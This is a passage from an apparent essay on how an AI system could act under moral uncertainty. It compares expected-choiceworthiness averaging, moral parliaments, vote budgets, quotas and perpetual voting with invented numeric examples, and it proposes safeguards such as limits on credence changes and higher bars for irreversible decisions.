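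MEC also handles the earlier examples, even when the AI makes one decision at a time. The city's reservoir scores −3, +1 and +1 on three equally credible theories, an average of −1/3, so the AI rejects it. It rejects the road and the laboratory for the same reason, and every theory ends at 0 instead of −1. On the country estate, the deer bridge averages +1 if Theory 3 loses one point from it and −1/3 if Theory 3 loses five, so the AI builds it in the first case and not in the second, without any negotiation. This works because the decisions are independent, so the score of a package is the sum of the scores of its parts.

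The credences can change, as long as the AI changes them only in response to evidence and follows the ordinary rules of probability. It can then treat which theory is true as one more unknown fact, and make a plan with a branch for each thing it might learn. When the evidence arrives, the branch it planned still has the highest score.

The river valley shows the difference from a parliament. The AI has 60 per cent credence in Theory A, and a study at the end of the first year will move this to 75 or 45 per cent with equal probability. These are invented yearly scores:

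| | Theory A | Theory B | MEC at 60% in A | MEC at 75% | MEC at 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent pumps | 8 | −10 | 0.8 | 3.5 | −1.9 |
| Build the dam | 7 | −20 | −3.8 | 0.25 | −7.85 |
| Leave the river wild | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The AI rents pumps for a year, reads the study, and then keeps the pumps or sends them back. Over ten years it expects 16.55 points, compared with 8 without the study. It would therefore give up as much as 8.55 points for research that Theory A's delegates wanted to block, and it has no reason to build the dam.

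MEC, however, protects against drift no better than a parliament does. If one software update cut the credence to 45 per cent and the next restored it to 75, though nobody had learned anything, the AI would return the pumps and then rent them again.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend MEC in *Moral Uncertainty* by arguing that we should treat moral uncertainty like any other kind. Someone who hasn't worked out the thousandth digit of π should pay up to ten cents for a bet that wins a dollar if it is a 7, even though the answer is a necessary truth. They also imagine Sophie, who is sure she shouldn't eat a person but unsure whether chickens are persons in the relevant sense. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. It would be bizarre if whether she should eat chicken depended on which it was. An AI that used a parliament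 for moral doubts and ordinary expected value for factual ones would have to classify doubts like Sophie's, and its verdicts could change when somebody reclassified them.

### When the theories share no scale

The theories in these examples share a unit only because the scores were invented that way. Where real theories have no common unit, defenders of MEC have to rescale the scores before averaging them.

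The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed giving every theory the same distance between its best and worst options. MacAskill and colleagues object that this favours theories that put nearly everything into two categories. They describe a woman with 99 per cent credence in a utilitarian theory whose scale runs from saving 10 billion lives to condemning 10 billion people to lives of agony. She has 1 per cent credence in an absolutist theory on which every lie is among the worst things one can do. Under Lockhart's rule, a lie counts as much as the 10 billion lives of agony, so she must not lie to a murderer at the door, even to save her family.

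They prefer to equalise the variance, which measures how far a theory's scores spread around their average. To do this, they subtract the theory's mean from each score and divide the result by the theory's standard deviation (the square root of the variance). A theory that scored all options the same would have no influence on any choice, and the standard deviation measures how far a theory is from that indifference. Giving all theories the same standard deviation therefore gives theories with the same credence "equal say". Ecoffet and Lehman's variance voting applies this idea to learning agents.

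The calculation can use only the options in the present choice (the narrow version) or all conceivable options (the broad version). MacAskill and colleagues tentatively favour the narrow version, mainly because nobody could work out where an option stands among all conceivable options.

For an AI that makes many decisions, the narrow version removes most of MEC's stability. In a choice between two options, every theory that isn't indifferent gives +1 to the option it prefers and −1 to the other, however large the difference was before rescaling. The result is a majority vote weighted by credence. All three of the city's projects pass again, and every theory ends at −1. Jenny, with 80 per cent credence in utilitarianism, kills the one person for certain when she considers that choice alone, but lets the two die when she considers it together with the donation. This is the small-worlds problem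 again, and it is worse here than in bargaining, which gave her a one in five chance of not killing anybody.

As with Ecoffet and Lehman's doomsday action, an option that nobody chooses can also reverse a decision. In one of MacAskill and colleagues' cases, a manager has three job applicants and three moral views:

| | Virtue theory (30%) | Non-consequentialism (30%) | Consequentialism (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
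| First | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Last | C | A | B |

With 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, C wins with 110 points, ahead of A with 100 and B with 90. If A withdraws the day before the offer goes out, B beats C by 60 to 40, even though the manager has learned nothing new about B or C. Variance voting gives the same results if each theory's scores are evenly spaced.

Mixing theories of different kinds can have an even stranger result, in which evidence for a theory leads to the option that theory ranks last. Suppose Theory 1 ranks three options, with A first and C last, without scoring them. Theories 2 and 3 share a scale, on which Theory 2 gives A, B and C the scores 20, 10 and 0, and Theory 3 gives them 0, 10 and 20. A natural procedure is to average the theories that share a scale, weighted by credence, and then let the combined group vote against the rest. If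 Theory 1 has 4/7 of the credence and Theory 3 has 3/7, A wins. Now suppose new evidence raises Theory 2 from zero to 2/9, leaving Theory 1 with 4/9 and Theory 3 with 3/9. The combined group now has 5/9 of the credence and puts C first, so C wins, even though Theory 2 ranks it last. MacAskill and colleagues consider this a serious problem for the procedure, and the philosopher Christian Tarsney has told them that a single-step version has a similar one.

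They accept that their own account can lead to intransitive preferences, which form loops across different choices. They reply that whether an agent follows a dominated sequence depends on whether it should foresee its later choices and plan for them. Planning helps when later choices are foreseeable, but the city's AI could approve a reservoir in March without knowing that anyone would propose a road in June.

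The broad version avoids these reversals because it fixes the scale once. But somebody must decide which options to count, and how heavily, and that decision sets how much influence each theory has. Jenny's numbers show by how much. For the utilitarian theory, the choice about killing is worth 1 point and the donation 10, and for common-sense morality it is the other way round. We can equalise the theories' variance over different mixtures of such choices and then ask how confident in utilitarianism Jenny must be before she kills the one to save the two:

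| Choices used to set the scale | Credence in utilitarianism needed |
|---|---|
| Nine about donations for each one about killing | 97% |
| Equal numbers of each | 91% |
| Nine about killing for each one about donations | 78% |

At 80 per cent credence, Jenny kills only under the last scale. If one developer built the scale from a hospital's records and another built it from a charity's accounts, their AI systems could have the same credences and reach opposite verdicts, though each system would be consistent with itself.

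In a 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred at least one version of MEC to bargaining. In the published paper, they find that MEC with a rescaling rule of this general kind also does many of the things people hoped a parliament would do, and they call it an open question which approach is better.

### Patient and impatient theories

A common scale can still fail over time if the theories disagree about whether a benefit matters less the later it comes. An AI might have some credence both in views on which it does and in views on which timing makes no difference.

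To see the problem, take two equally credible theories with extreme daily discount factors, 0.9 and 0.5. On the first, a unit of benefit tomorrow is worth 0.9 of a unit today, and on the second it is worth half. The AI gives them equal weight and adds up their scores:

| | Factor 0.9 | Factor 0.5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units today | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 14 units tomorrow | 12.6 | 7 | 19.6 |
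| 10 units on day 10 | 3.487 | 0.010 | 3.497 |
| 14 units on day 11 | 4.393 | 0.007 | 4.400 |

The AI takes 10 units today over 14 tomorrow, but when the same choice is ten days away, it plans to wait for the 14. If it applies equal weights again on day 10, it abandons that plan and takes the 10, because the choice is now between today and tomorrow. It switches without having learned anything new, and an AI following any one of the theories alone would have kept its original preference.

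A trader could profit from this. Today the AI would pay 0.1 units to exchange a claim on 10 units on day 10 for a claim on 14 units on day 11. On day 10 it would pay another 0.1 units to change back. It would end with its original claim and 0.2 units less, so this sequence of trades is dominated by not trading.

Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that the difficulty is general. They consider people who each discount the future at a constant rate and must choose one stream of consumption for everybody. If the rates differ, any way of combining their preferences sometimes overrules a unanimous preference, makes one person a dictator, or is time-inconsistent. A weighted sum of their scores is always biased towards the present, as in the example.

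They also ran laboratory experiments in which one participant made decisions on behalf of several others with different discount factors. Three quarters of these "social planners" were biased towards the present, and fewer than 2 per cent were time-consistent.

Voting doesn't solve this problem for a parliament. Jackson and Yariv show that, in these cases, any voting rule that respects unanimity and has no dictator will produce cycles unless the available streams of consumption are severely restricted.

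Millner and Heal argue in *Collective Intertemporal Choice* that Jackson and Yariv's conclusion conflates different requirements. Time consistency means that a plan that is best on one date remains best on later dates. Time invariance, as Millner and Heal define it, means that preferences stay the same when everything shifts by the same amount of time. A group that uses a weighted score can be time-consistent if it gives up time invariance.

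In the example, that means the AI must keep judging everything from the standpoint of day 0. The weight of the patient theory relative to the impatient one then grows by a factor of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, every day, and reaches about 357 to 1 by day 10. The AI waits for the 14 units as planned, but the impatient theory has less than 0.3 per cent of the influence, even though the AI still considers the two theories equally likely. A second AI with the same design and credences, switched on for the first time on day 10, would take the 10 units.

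No serious moral theory halves the value of a benefit for each day of delay, but smaller differences in discounting have the same effect more slowly. With yearly discount factors of 1 and 0.97, the AI prefers 100 units this year to 101 next year, but prefers 101 units in year 51 to 100 in year 50. This wouldn't affect an AI that plans the week's deliveries, but it might affect one that manages a forest or a pension fund.

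### When the parties disagree about the facts

MEC normally uses one set of factual beliefs for all the theories. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, asked what a shared AI should do when its owners differ in their beliefs as well as their goals. The owners might be two nations or a couple with a domestic robot. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, state the result most clearly.

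A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would give one party a better expected result, by that party's own beliefs, without giving another a worse one. Write h for what the AI has observed so far, and w₁ and w₂ for the parties' starting weights. P₁(h) is the probability that Party 1 would have given those observations in advance, taking the AI's own actions as given. E₁(a) is the benefit Party 1 expects from action a, by its own beliefs. The theorem says that a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if there are starting weights for which it always picks the action that maximises

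w₁ × P₁(h) × E₁(a) + w₂ × P₂(h) × E₂(a)

The weights therefore shift towards whichever party predicts better. Two parties might start with equal weights, with Party 1 giving rain a probability of 0.8 each day and Party 2 giving it 0.2. After one wet day the weights are 0.8 to 0.2, or 4:1. After a second they are 0.64 to 0.04, or 16:1, and Party 1 has 94 per cent of the influence.

Critch and Russell use the example of sharing a cake to explain why both parties would agree to this in advance. Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. If their robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27.

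No fixed weights can produce that bet. If Alice's weight is below a third, the robot always gives Bob the whole cake, and if her weight is above two thirds, it always gives Alice the whole cake. In between, it splits the cake, whatever the colour. At exactly a third or two thirds, it is indifferent between two of these options, but no way of breaking the tie gives both people 27. An AI that maximised a fixed weighted score would therefore leave at least one of them worse off than the bet would, by their own estimate, and would leave both worse off if it split the cake.

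But Alice's and Bob's estimates of the bet can't both be right. If the real chance of a red cake is q, the bet is worth 30q to Alice and 30(1 − q) to Bob, and no value of q puts both above 20. Whatever q is, the bet gives them 30 points in total, while splitting the cake gives them 40. People are entitled to gamble what they own on their opinions, but it is less obvious that an AI should gamble on behalf of moral theories.

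If the theories share beliefs, the question doesn't arise. When P₁(h) and P₂(h) are always equal, the weights never move, and the formula reduces to a fixed weighted sum. Utilitarianism doesn't say whether it will rain, and neither does a theory of rights. An AI that makes one forecast and asks each theory to score the outcomes meets this condition, so Critch's result gives it no reason to change its weights. (Wei Dai's Tom and Eve also agree about the odds. Control passes from one to the other because they care about different universes.)

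The theories are more like Critch's parties when each delegate is a separate language model that makes its own forecasts, or when the seats represent groups of people who disagree about the facts. Some moral outlooks also include factual claims, such as that God exists or that people can't change. If the AI applied the theorem in these cases, a delegate with a good weather model could gain a 16:1 advantage for its moral theory in two days, even though the weather is no evidence about which moral theory is right.

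The shift makes sense for one kind of prediction, where the observation is evidence about morality and each delegate is certain of its own theory, as Lloyd recommends. In that case, Critch's formula and MEC agree. In the study of Theories A and B, someone certain of Theory A would give a 62.5 per cent chance that the study supports it, and someone certain of Theory B would give that result a 31.25 per cent chance. Starting from 60:40, a result in favour of Theory A moves the weights to 60 × 0.625 against 40 × 0.3125, or 3:1, which matches the 75 per cent credence that the AI itself would reach.

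The theorem also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs in advance and still disagree, and that the policy stays in force afterwards. But once Bob sees that the cake is red and that he gets none of it, he has good reason to ask for a new robot.

### The price in fanaticism

A fixed common scale brings stability, but it lets a theory with very little credence decide the outcome. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with another version of FROBO, the firefighting robot. The robot can save a collapsed person in the room on the right or open the room on the left, which has an even chance of containing four people.

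| | Utilitarianism (99%) | Deontology (1%) | MEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

FROBO goes right because a theory it thinks is 99 per cent likely to be false assigns larger numbers to the options. Szabo and colleagues prove that, under MEC, adding theories with arbitrarily small credence can determine the whole ranking of the options, whatever theories and options the AI starts with.

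Infinite stakes are worse. If lying is infinitely wrong on some theory, any credence in that theory above zero makes the expected wrongness of lying outweigh every finite benefit. Almost any action is also infinitely wrong on one conceivable theory and infinitely right on another, so its expected score is undefined. MacAskill and colleagues admit that this "breaks MEC". They mainly reply that ordinary decision theory has the same problem, for example with a small chance of an infinitely good heaven, and that whatever solves it there will probably solve it here. This is a fair philosophical defence of MEC, but an engineer still has to decide what the AI does until somebody finds the solution.

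Szabo and colleagues propose replacing the average. One option is to discard the most extreme scores for each action, up to a chosen share of the credence at each end, and average the rest. Another is to use the median, which can't be fanatical in their sense. But once one theory has more than half the credence, the others don't affect the median.

Both also lose MEC's consistency over time. The reservoir's scores are −3, +1 and +1, so its median is +1 and it passes, as do the road and the laboratory. Trimming fails in a similar way when the objections come from theories with little credence. Suppose there are twenty theories with 5 per cent credence each, and twenty projects that each score −30 on a different theory and +1 on the other nineteen. If the AI discards the most extreme 10 per cent at each end, the −30 disappears and each project passes. After all twenty projects, every theory's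 total is −11. Ordinary MEC would have given each project an average of −0.55 and rejected it.

Rescaling over a broad set of choices is a gentler remedy, because it limits each theory's total influence. Suppose there are 10,000 yes-or-no decisions, and they all matter equally according to one theory. If only one of them matters according to a rival theory, the rival's whole variance falls on that decision, and a credence of about 1 per cent is enough for it to prevail there. This looks more like the deal that vote-trading delegates would have made than like fanaticism, since the rival has no influence over the other 9,999.

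But every remedy leaves a choice between recklessness, timidity and inconsistent preferences. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas set out this choice for uncertainty about outcomes, and the same reasoning works with credences in theories. Suppose Option 0 is worth 1 point on every theory, while Option 1 is worth 10 points on theories with 99 per cent of the credence and nothing on the rest. Each further option multiplies the payoff by ten and cuts the remaining credence by 1 per cent. It seems reasonable to prefer each option to the one before, since the payoff grows enormously and the credence hardly falls. After a thousand steps, however, the payoff depends on theories with about 0.004 per cent of the credence.

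An AI that accepts every step and has transitive preferences is reckless, because it must give up the certain point for this last option. If it refuses some step however large the next payoff is, it is timid. If it accepts every step but still prefers Option 0 to the last option, its preferences form a loop. An AI can therefore avoid both recklessness and loops only by being timid. MEC with no limit on the stakes is reckless, and a parliament's majority preferences can form loops.

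The usual way to be timid is to cap how good or bad things can be under a theory. MacAskill and colleagues point out that this makes decisions depend oddly on the past. If a theory's total can't exceed 1,000 points and the world has already reached 990, the AI can add at most 10, so saving a million lives might count for less under that theory than keeping a minor promise does under another. If the world's history had been worse, the same AI would put the million lives first.

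### Following one theory

My Favourite Theory needs no common scale, and a theory with 1 per cent credence can't determine the choice while another has more. The ranking of plans stays the same as long as the favourite theory does. This is the core of Gustafsson and Torpman's defence of the rule, although the rule needs some extra clauses to stay consistent.

MacAskill and colleagues imagine John, who is evenly divided between a radical anti-abortion view and a pro-choice one. If he may follow either at any time, he could sabotage a clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday. Gustafsson and Torpman's version has a clause for ties that tells him not to follow whichever of his equally credible theories he has violated more recently, so after Wednesday he must stay with the anti-abortion view. This is consistent, but an AI's first decision could settle which theory governs all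 the later ones. A thousand copies with identical credences might start with different cases and end up permanently following different theories.

Under another clause, Gustafsson and Torpman treat two theories as one only if the agent is certain that it will never face a case where they disagree. An AI that expects to handle more cases can therefore merge fewer theories. MacAskill and colleagues describe someone who has 2 per cent credence in utilitarianism and divides the other 98 per cent evenly among 98 slightly different versions of prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off. Utilitarianism is the favourite theory, and it wins even when all 98 versions of prioritarianism agree that it is wrong. Gustafsson has suggested grouping theories that share a scale, choosing the group with the most credence and using MEC within it. This helps only if the 98 versions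 are comparable with one another.

The defence also depended on the favourite not changing. In Gustafsson's later case against the rule, the agent takes the one-sided option over the compromise whichever theory the new paper supports. Variance voting over just those two options makes the same mistake, because it rescales each theory's scores to +1 and −1. MEC on a common scale picks the compromise, by 4 points to 3.4, because the one-sided option gains one point on the favoured theory and loses three on the other. That comparison requires the common scale that Gustafsson and Torpman had hoped to do without.

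## Which designs limit these failures, and what do they cost?

Without a common scale, a parliament needs another way to tell which decisions matter most to each theory. It can give delegates a limited number of votes or strong claims and observe which decisions they use them on. Other designs track past wins, hold delegates to a plan, or add safeguards for changes to the credences and for irreversible decisions. Researchers have tried only a few of these designs in AI systems, and only in small ones.

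### A budget of votes

The economist Alessandra Casella proposed storable votes, which voters can spread as they like over a series of yes-or-no decisions. *An experimental study of storable votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, 2006) tested a version in which each voter has one regular vote per decision and a few bonus votes to add at any point. The side with more votes wins, and everyone sees how many votes the others have left.

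Jenny's two delegates could use this to reach the outcome that is good for both theories. Suppose the theories have equal credence, each delegate has two bonus votes, and the first decision is whether to kill one person to save two. Winning this vote is worth 10 to common-sense morality, so its delegate casts three votes against the killing. Winning is worth only 1 to utilitarianism, so its delegate casts one vote and saves both bonus votes. The utilitarian delegate then wins the vote on the donation by three to one. Jenny lets the two die and funds the work on extinction risk, and each theory scores 10 instead of the 5.5 it could expect from separate coin tosses.

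Because the delegates made no deal, neither could break one. The utilitarian delegate didn't need to know about the donation, as long as it expected something worth more than 1 point to come up later. Storable votes can also stop the city's three projects. If each delegate saves its two bonus votes to oppose the project that would make its theory lose 3 points, every project fails by three votes to two.

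A minority gets less protection. Suppose utilitarianism has sixty delegates and common-sense morality forty, and each delegate has four votes in all. If the forty cast 120 votes against the killing, the sixty could outvote them with 180 and still win the donation by 60 to 40. The sixty would be risking 10 points to gain 1, because if the forty had saved their bonus votes, the forty would win the donation by 120 to 60. A majority that knew the minority's plan, however, could win both decisions. *Minorities and Storable Votes* (Casella, Palfrey and Riezman, 2008) finds that a minority wins only when it cares strongly and the majority cares little.

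*Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections* (Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2008) uses student elections to estimate the effects of a bonus vote. The estimates suggest that a minority with especially intense preferences would have a 15 to 30 per cent chance of winning at least one contest. If it did, there would be an 85 to 95 per cent chance that total welfare rose.

The 2006 experiment put about 180 students into groups of two, three or six. Casella and her co-authors measured how much of the possible gain over random decisions each group achieved. Compared with ordinary voting, storable votes raised that share by 38 percentage points in groups of two and 4 in groups of six, but lowered it by 3 in groups of three. Ordinary majority voting already works fairly well with three voters. With storable votes, someone who has saved votes can override the other two on the last decision even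 if they care little about it, because leftover votes have no other use.

The students rarely used the best strategy, but nearly all cast more votes when more was at stake. That was enough for the groups' results to closely match the theory's predictions, so an AI's delegates might not need to calculate perfectly either. The evidence from AI is weaker. Ecoffet and Lehman's trained voters sometimes saved their budgets for a second dilemma, but training was often unstable.

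Designers also have to decide how to combine budgets with credences. Under quadratic voting, the budget used rises with the square of the number of votes cast, so three votes use nine units. In *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting*, Casella and Sanchez (2019) simulated both systems using Californians' views on four ballot proposals. Quadratic voting gave minorities more victories and produced higher average welfare than storable votes did. But if the AI divides the budget among theories by credence, splitting a theory into variants lets them cast more votes in total from the same combined budget.

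Ecoffet and Lehman give an example with 60 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 40 per cent in deontology. Each theory's budget equals its credence, and its votes equal the square root of its budget, so utilitarianism gets 0.77 votes and deontology gets 0.63. If someone then splits deontology into two variants with 20 per cent credence each, the two variants get 0.45 votes each, or 0.89 together, and deontology wins. To avoid this, Ecoffet and Lehman gave every theory the same budget and multiplied its votes by its credence afterwards.

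### A quota on strong claims

A budget can limit what delegates claim as well as how they vote. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) starts with two people who must choose between two options. Each person prefers one option either mildly (worth 1) or strongly (worth 2), and each person's four possible preferences are equally likely. Ideally, the person with the stronger preference would win any disagreement. But if they simply report how much they care, both will say 2.

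With a hundred such decisions, the rule can require each person to report each of the four possibilities exactly 25 times. Anyone who calls a minor matter important must then call an important matter minor, and will probably lose the decision they care about more. So people do best by being as truthful as the quota allows.

Jackson and Sonnenschein prove this for a wide class of decisions. As the number of linked decisions grows, the results approach what the rule would choose based on everyone's true preferences, and the most that any member of a coalition can gain by manipulating them approaches zero. The proof doesn't require payments or a common scale for comparing different people's preferences. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrects one of the bounds, but the share of false reports still approaches zero.

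The quota itself forces some false reports, because a delegate's real preferences won't divide into exact quarters. In the example, a delegate facing four decisions would have to misstate its preferences on about 1.3 of them on average. With a hundred decisions it would do so on about 7, and with ten thousand on about 69, or less than 1 per cent.

An AI could set a quota on reports of serious loss before it lets two theories trade votes. If Theory 3's delegates could report a serious loss only ten times in a hundred, they would have less reason to exaggerate how bad the deer bridge would be according to their theory.

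The quota is hard to choose. The theorem assumes that everyone knows how often each preference occurs and that the decisions are independent. If the AI starts working for a meat company, delegates for a theory that condemns factory farming may find something seriously wrong in 60 out of 100 decisions, and a quota of ten would force them to call 50 of those minor. The method also collects all the reports at once. If decisions arrive one by one over a year, delegates with unused claims in December will use them on trivial matters. The theorem is about ideal agents, and nobody seems to have tested the method in an AI parliament so far.

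### Taking past losses into account

Perpetual voting, which Martin Lackner introduced in 2020, gives more weight to voters who have won less often. *Perpetual Voting* (Lackner and Maly, 2021) compares several versions. In one, Perpetual PAV, a voter's weight is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of past results the voter approved of. Voters don't have to plan when to use their influence, because the rule adjusts their weights automatically.

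Suppose an AI has seventy delegates for Theory A and thirty for Theory B, and the two sides disagree four times in a row:

| Round | Theory A's total weight | Theory B's total weight | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 30 | A |
| 2 | 70 ÷ 2 = 35 | 30 | A |
| 3 | 70 ÷ 3 = 23.3 | 30 | B |
| 4 | 70 ÷ 3 = 23.3 | 30 ÷ 2 = 15 | A |

After ten rounds Theory A has won seven times and Theory B three. Under ordinary majority voting, Theory A would have won all ten.

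Every win counts equally under this rule, whatever the stakes, so winning a vote about stationery reduces a theory's future weight as much as winning a vote about a dam. All three of the city's projects still pass, and every theory ends at −1.

Unanimous decisions can distort the weights too. If the AI first makes ten of them, every delegate's weight falls to 1/11. Theory B then has to lose fifteen disputed votes, rather than two, before it wins one. An AI makes many decisions that nobody disputes, and someone who controls the agenda could add more. The designers could leave unanimous votes out of the count, but a motion with 99 supporters out of a hundred would have nearly the same effect as a unanimous one.

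Perpetual voting also assumes a fixed electorate, but a moral parliament's electorate can change. Suppose that after a hundred disputed rounds, Theory A has 70 wins and Theory B has 30. A new theory then takes one seat from Theory A, and its delegate starts with no past wins. Theory A's 69 remaining delegates have a total weight of 69/71, Theory B's 30 delegates have 30/31, and the new delegate has 1, so the new theory wins if all three theories back different options. The AI could prevent this by giving new delegates the average number of past wins.

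Other work on long-run fairness measures how much each result is worth. *Beyond Proportional Individual Guarantees for Binary Perpetual Voting* (2024) describes a model by Conitzer, Freeman and Shah in which each decision can have any number of options, and each option can be worth any positive amount to each person. A person's fair share is then a share of value by their own standards instead of a share of wins. A related aim is to maximise the product of everyone's long-run totals, which for Jenny would again mean letting the two die and funding extinction-risk work. But delegates would have to report their scores, so they could exaggerate again. Lackner and Maly also point out that the model doesn't take decisions one at a time. An AI usually has to.

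Recent theorems show how much fairness is possible when decisions arrive one at a time. *Online Temporal Voting* (Borodin and Lueger, 2026) describes a standard called proportional justified representation. If 40 per cent of voters share an acceptable option in half of all rounds, at least one of them, not necessarily the same one each time, should approve of the result in 20 per cent of rounds. Perpetual Phragmén, a rule that decides each round as it arrives, meets this standard. Elkind and colleagues have proved that no such rule can always meet a stronger standard, which requires some single member of the group to approve that often.

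Borodin and Lueger also show that under several of these rules, including Perpetual Phragmén, a voter can't get a better result in the current round by lying. But a lie can still help the voter in later rounds. Suppose Theory B's thirty delegates like a clinic that will win without their votes. Under Perpetual PAV, if they pretend to dislike it, they keep their full weight and can win the third vote instead of the fifth.

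A rule called Serial Dictator, under which voters take turns deciding, removes this incentive and comes close to proportional representation over many rounds. It would be dangerous for an AI, because even if only one delegate in a thousand would vote to shut down the internet forever, that delegate would be certain to get a turn to decide.

If the AI could collect every ballot before making its first decision, it could use the fast method in *Full Justified Representation in Temporal Voting* (Teh, 2026) to meet a demanding standard that also covers groups whose members only partly agree. An AI that decides day by day can't use this method, but its supervisors could apply the paper's test to a year's record of votes. The test is fast and works whatever rule the AI followed. If the record fails, the test identifies a group that got too little.

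Teh also mentions that Chandak and colleagues combined votes from models trained on different countries' answers to the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a driverless car should spare. This is fairly close to a moral parliament, although the models represented countries rather than moral theories.

### Keeping to a plan, foreseeing later votes or voting afresh

An AI can treat its earlier plans in three ways. It can keep to them even if its delegates would now vote differently. It can let the delegates foresee later votes and plan around them. Or it can vote afresh each time, as if there had been no plan. (Decision theorists call these resolute, sophisticated and myopic choice.)

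In the country estate example, the two theories that trade do best if the AI keeps to the plan, because each gains 4 points. If the AI votes again after building the bridge, Theory 2 gets nothing in return for its vote, and delegates who foresee such a broken promise don't trade at all.

The order changes when the AI learns something about ethics. In the river valley example, the AI has 60 per cent credence in Theory A, and a study after the first year will move that to 75 or 45 per cent. The table uses the yearly scores from the comparison with MEC and assumes majority rule. Each theory's column gives the ten-year total that someone certain of that theory would expect.

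| | What the AI does | Theory A | Theory B | Credence-weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to its first plan | rents pumps for ten years | 80 | −100 | 8 |
| Foresees later votes | builds the dam at once | 70 | −200 | −38 |
| Votes afresh each year | rents pumps, then follows the study | 53 | −38 | 16.55 |

Voting afresh does best here because the AI acts on its improved credences and its delegates, who consider only the current year, see no advantage in a dam. Foresight does worst because Theory A's delegates know they may lose their majority, so they use it while they can. The AI that keeps to its plan avoids the dam but doesn't benefit from the study.

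A plan to rent pumps for a year and then do what the study supports would also score 16.55. Theory A's majority would vote against it because a ten-year promise of pumps is better for their theory. So binding the AI to a plan helps only if the delegates who write the plan have a reason to let the AI act on what it learns.

Foresight helps in other cases. Ecoffet and Lehman's agent mostly stopped telling pointless lies to the guard once each theory's forecasts took account of how the whole parliament would vote. But they also construct a case where an agent that plans this way never settles on a path. Two equally credible theories disagree about the first step, and each first step leads to a different second choice. If the agent plans to take Theory 2's path, the second choice there spreads out Theory 2's scores slightly more than Theory 1's. Variance voting then gives Theory 1 the stronger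 vote, so the agent switches to Theory 1's path. There the effect is reversed, and the agent switches back. They suggest that an agent that took each path half the time might be stable.

One compromise would be to keep promises unless a recorded fact or argument has changed the credences. If credence in Theory 2 fell from 33 to 5 per cent because of a software update, the estate would still pay the workers, but the AI could reconsider if the fall came from a strong objection to the theory. Theory 2's delegates might accept this. They give up 1 point now for a promise worth 5, so the trade benefits their theory if the chance of losing the payment is below 80 per cent. This is only a proposal, and somebody would have to judge whether an argument or the update had caused the fall.

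### Limits on changes to credences

The strictest safeguard is to stop the AI from changing its own credences. Ecoffet and Lehman assumed that the designer would set them, perhaps after a survey of the people affected. An irrigation company then couldn't shift the seats by arguing with the AI, but it could still lobby the designer or try to influence the survey. The AI also couldn't correct its own moral mistakes, so someone else would have to. Ecoffet and Lehman's experiments used this arrangement but didn't test whether it could withstand an attack.

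The milder safeguards below are proposals. Researchers have measured how easily language models' moral judgements change, but there seems to be no published test of these safeguards in an AI parliament.

A speed limit might let each credence move by no more than two points a month. Raising a theory from 20 to over 50 per cent, which could otherwise take about a hundred conversations, would then take at least fifteen months, leaving time for someone to notice. But an excellent argument that should cut a theory from 50 to 10 per cent would take twenty months to do so. A speed limit also doesn't prevent a move from 49 to 51 per cent, which takes a month and can decide a thousand votes. The limit works better with a voting rule that doesn't let a bare majority decide everything.

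With a delay, the AI would record a new credence but wait three months before using it, and spend that time looking for the best replies. This helps against the irrigation company's one-sided arguments, because the AI has time to find the arguments the company left out. Unlike a speed limit, a delay lets a well-supported change take full effect as soon as the three months end. A delay works poorly in an emergency, where a theory's faults may become obvious only in the middle of a decision.

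Under both safeguards, delegates learn in advance that they will lose seats. If Theory A's credence has to fall from 60 to 40 per cent at two points a month, its delegates know in the first month that they will lose their majority within half a year. They could use that time to approve an irreversible project such as a dam. Any waiting period therefore needs a ban on irreversible decisions that depend on the old credences.

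Outside reviewers could check changes that a speed limit would let through. They could ask who supplied the arguments, whether a thousand copies of the AI had each counted the same argument, and whether a new theory on the list had only split an old one. They would need to check the yearly total as well as each change, because if only changes above two points went to review, twelve monthly changes of 1.9 points in the same direction would move a theory by almost 23 points without review.

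Reviewers can be wrong or corrupt, and lobbyists would target them. The designers could tell reviewers to judge only how a change came about, not whether its conclusion is right, but people tend to look harder for faults in arguments they dislike.

### A higher bar for what nobody can undo

Another proposal is to let ordinary decisions pass as usual but require, say, eighty delegates out of a hundred for an irreversible one. In the river valley, Theory A's sixty delegates could no longer build the dam, even if they foresaw losing their majority. Their best option in the first year would be to rent pumps, and the AI would then follow the study. The credence-weighted total would rise from −38 to 16.55, the same as for an AI that votes afresh.

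The higher bar also makes lotteries and taking turns much safer, because a theory with very little credence couldn't use its turn to do something permanent. It also doesn't give a tiny minority the veto it has when every theory must consent. The vaccination programme, with 99 per cent of the credence behind it, would pass easily.

The rule works badly when doing nothing also has irreversible effects. Suppose a rare fish will die out unless the AI opens a sluice by June, but opening it will permanently ruin a field. If opening the sluice requires eighty of the hundred votes, twenty-one delegates can block it and let the fish die out. The AI could return to its ordinary voting rule whenever both choices are irreversible, but then delegates would have a reason to claim that waiting does lasting harm.

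Delegates could also disguise a permanent decision as a temporary one. Theory A's delegates might rent the pumps on a thirty-year contract with an enormous cancellation fee, or approve the clearing of a forest one tree at a time. A useful definition of an irreversible decision would have to cover how hard a decision is to reverse and the combined effect of small ones. Delegates will disagree about this definition too, since under some theories the death of one fish is an irreversible loss.

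The table compares these designs. The brackets show how far researchers have tested each one.

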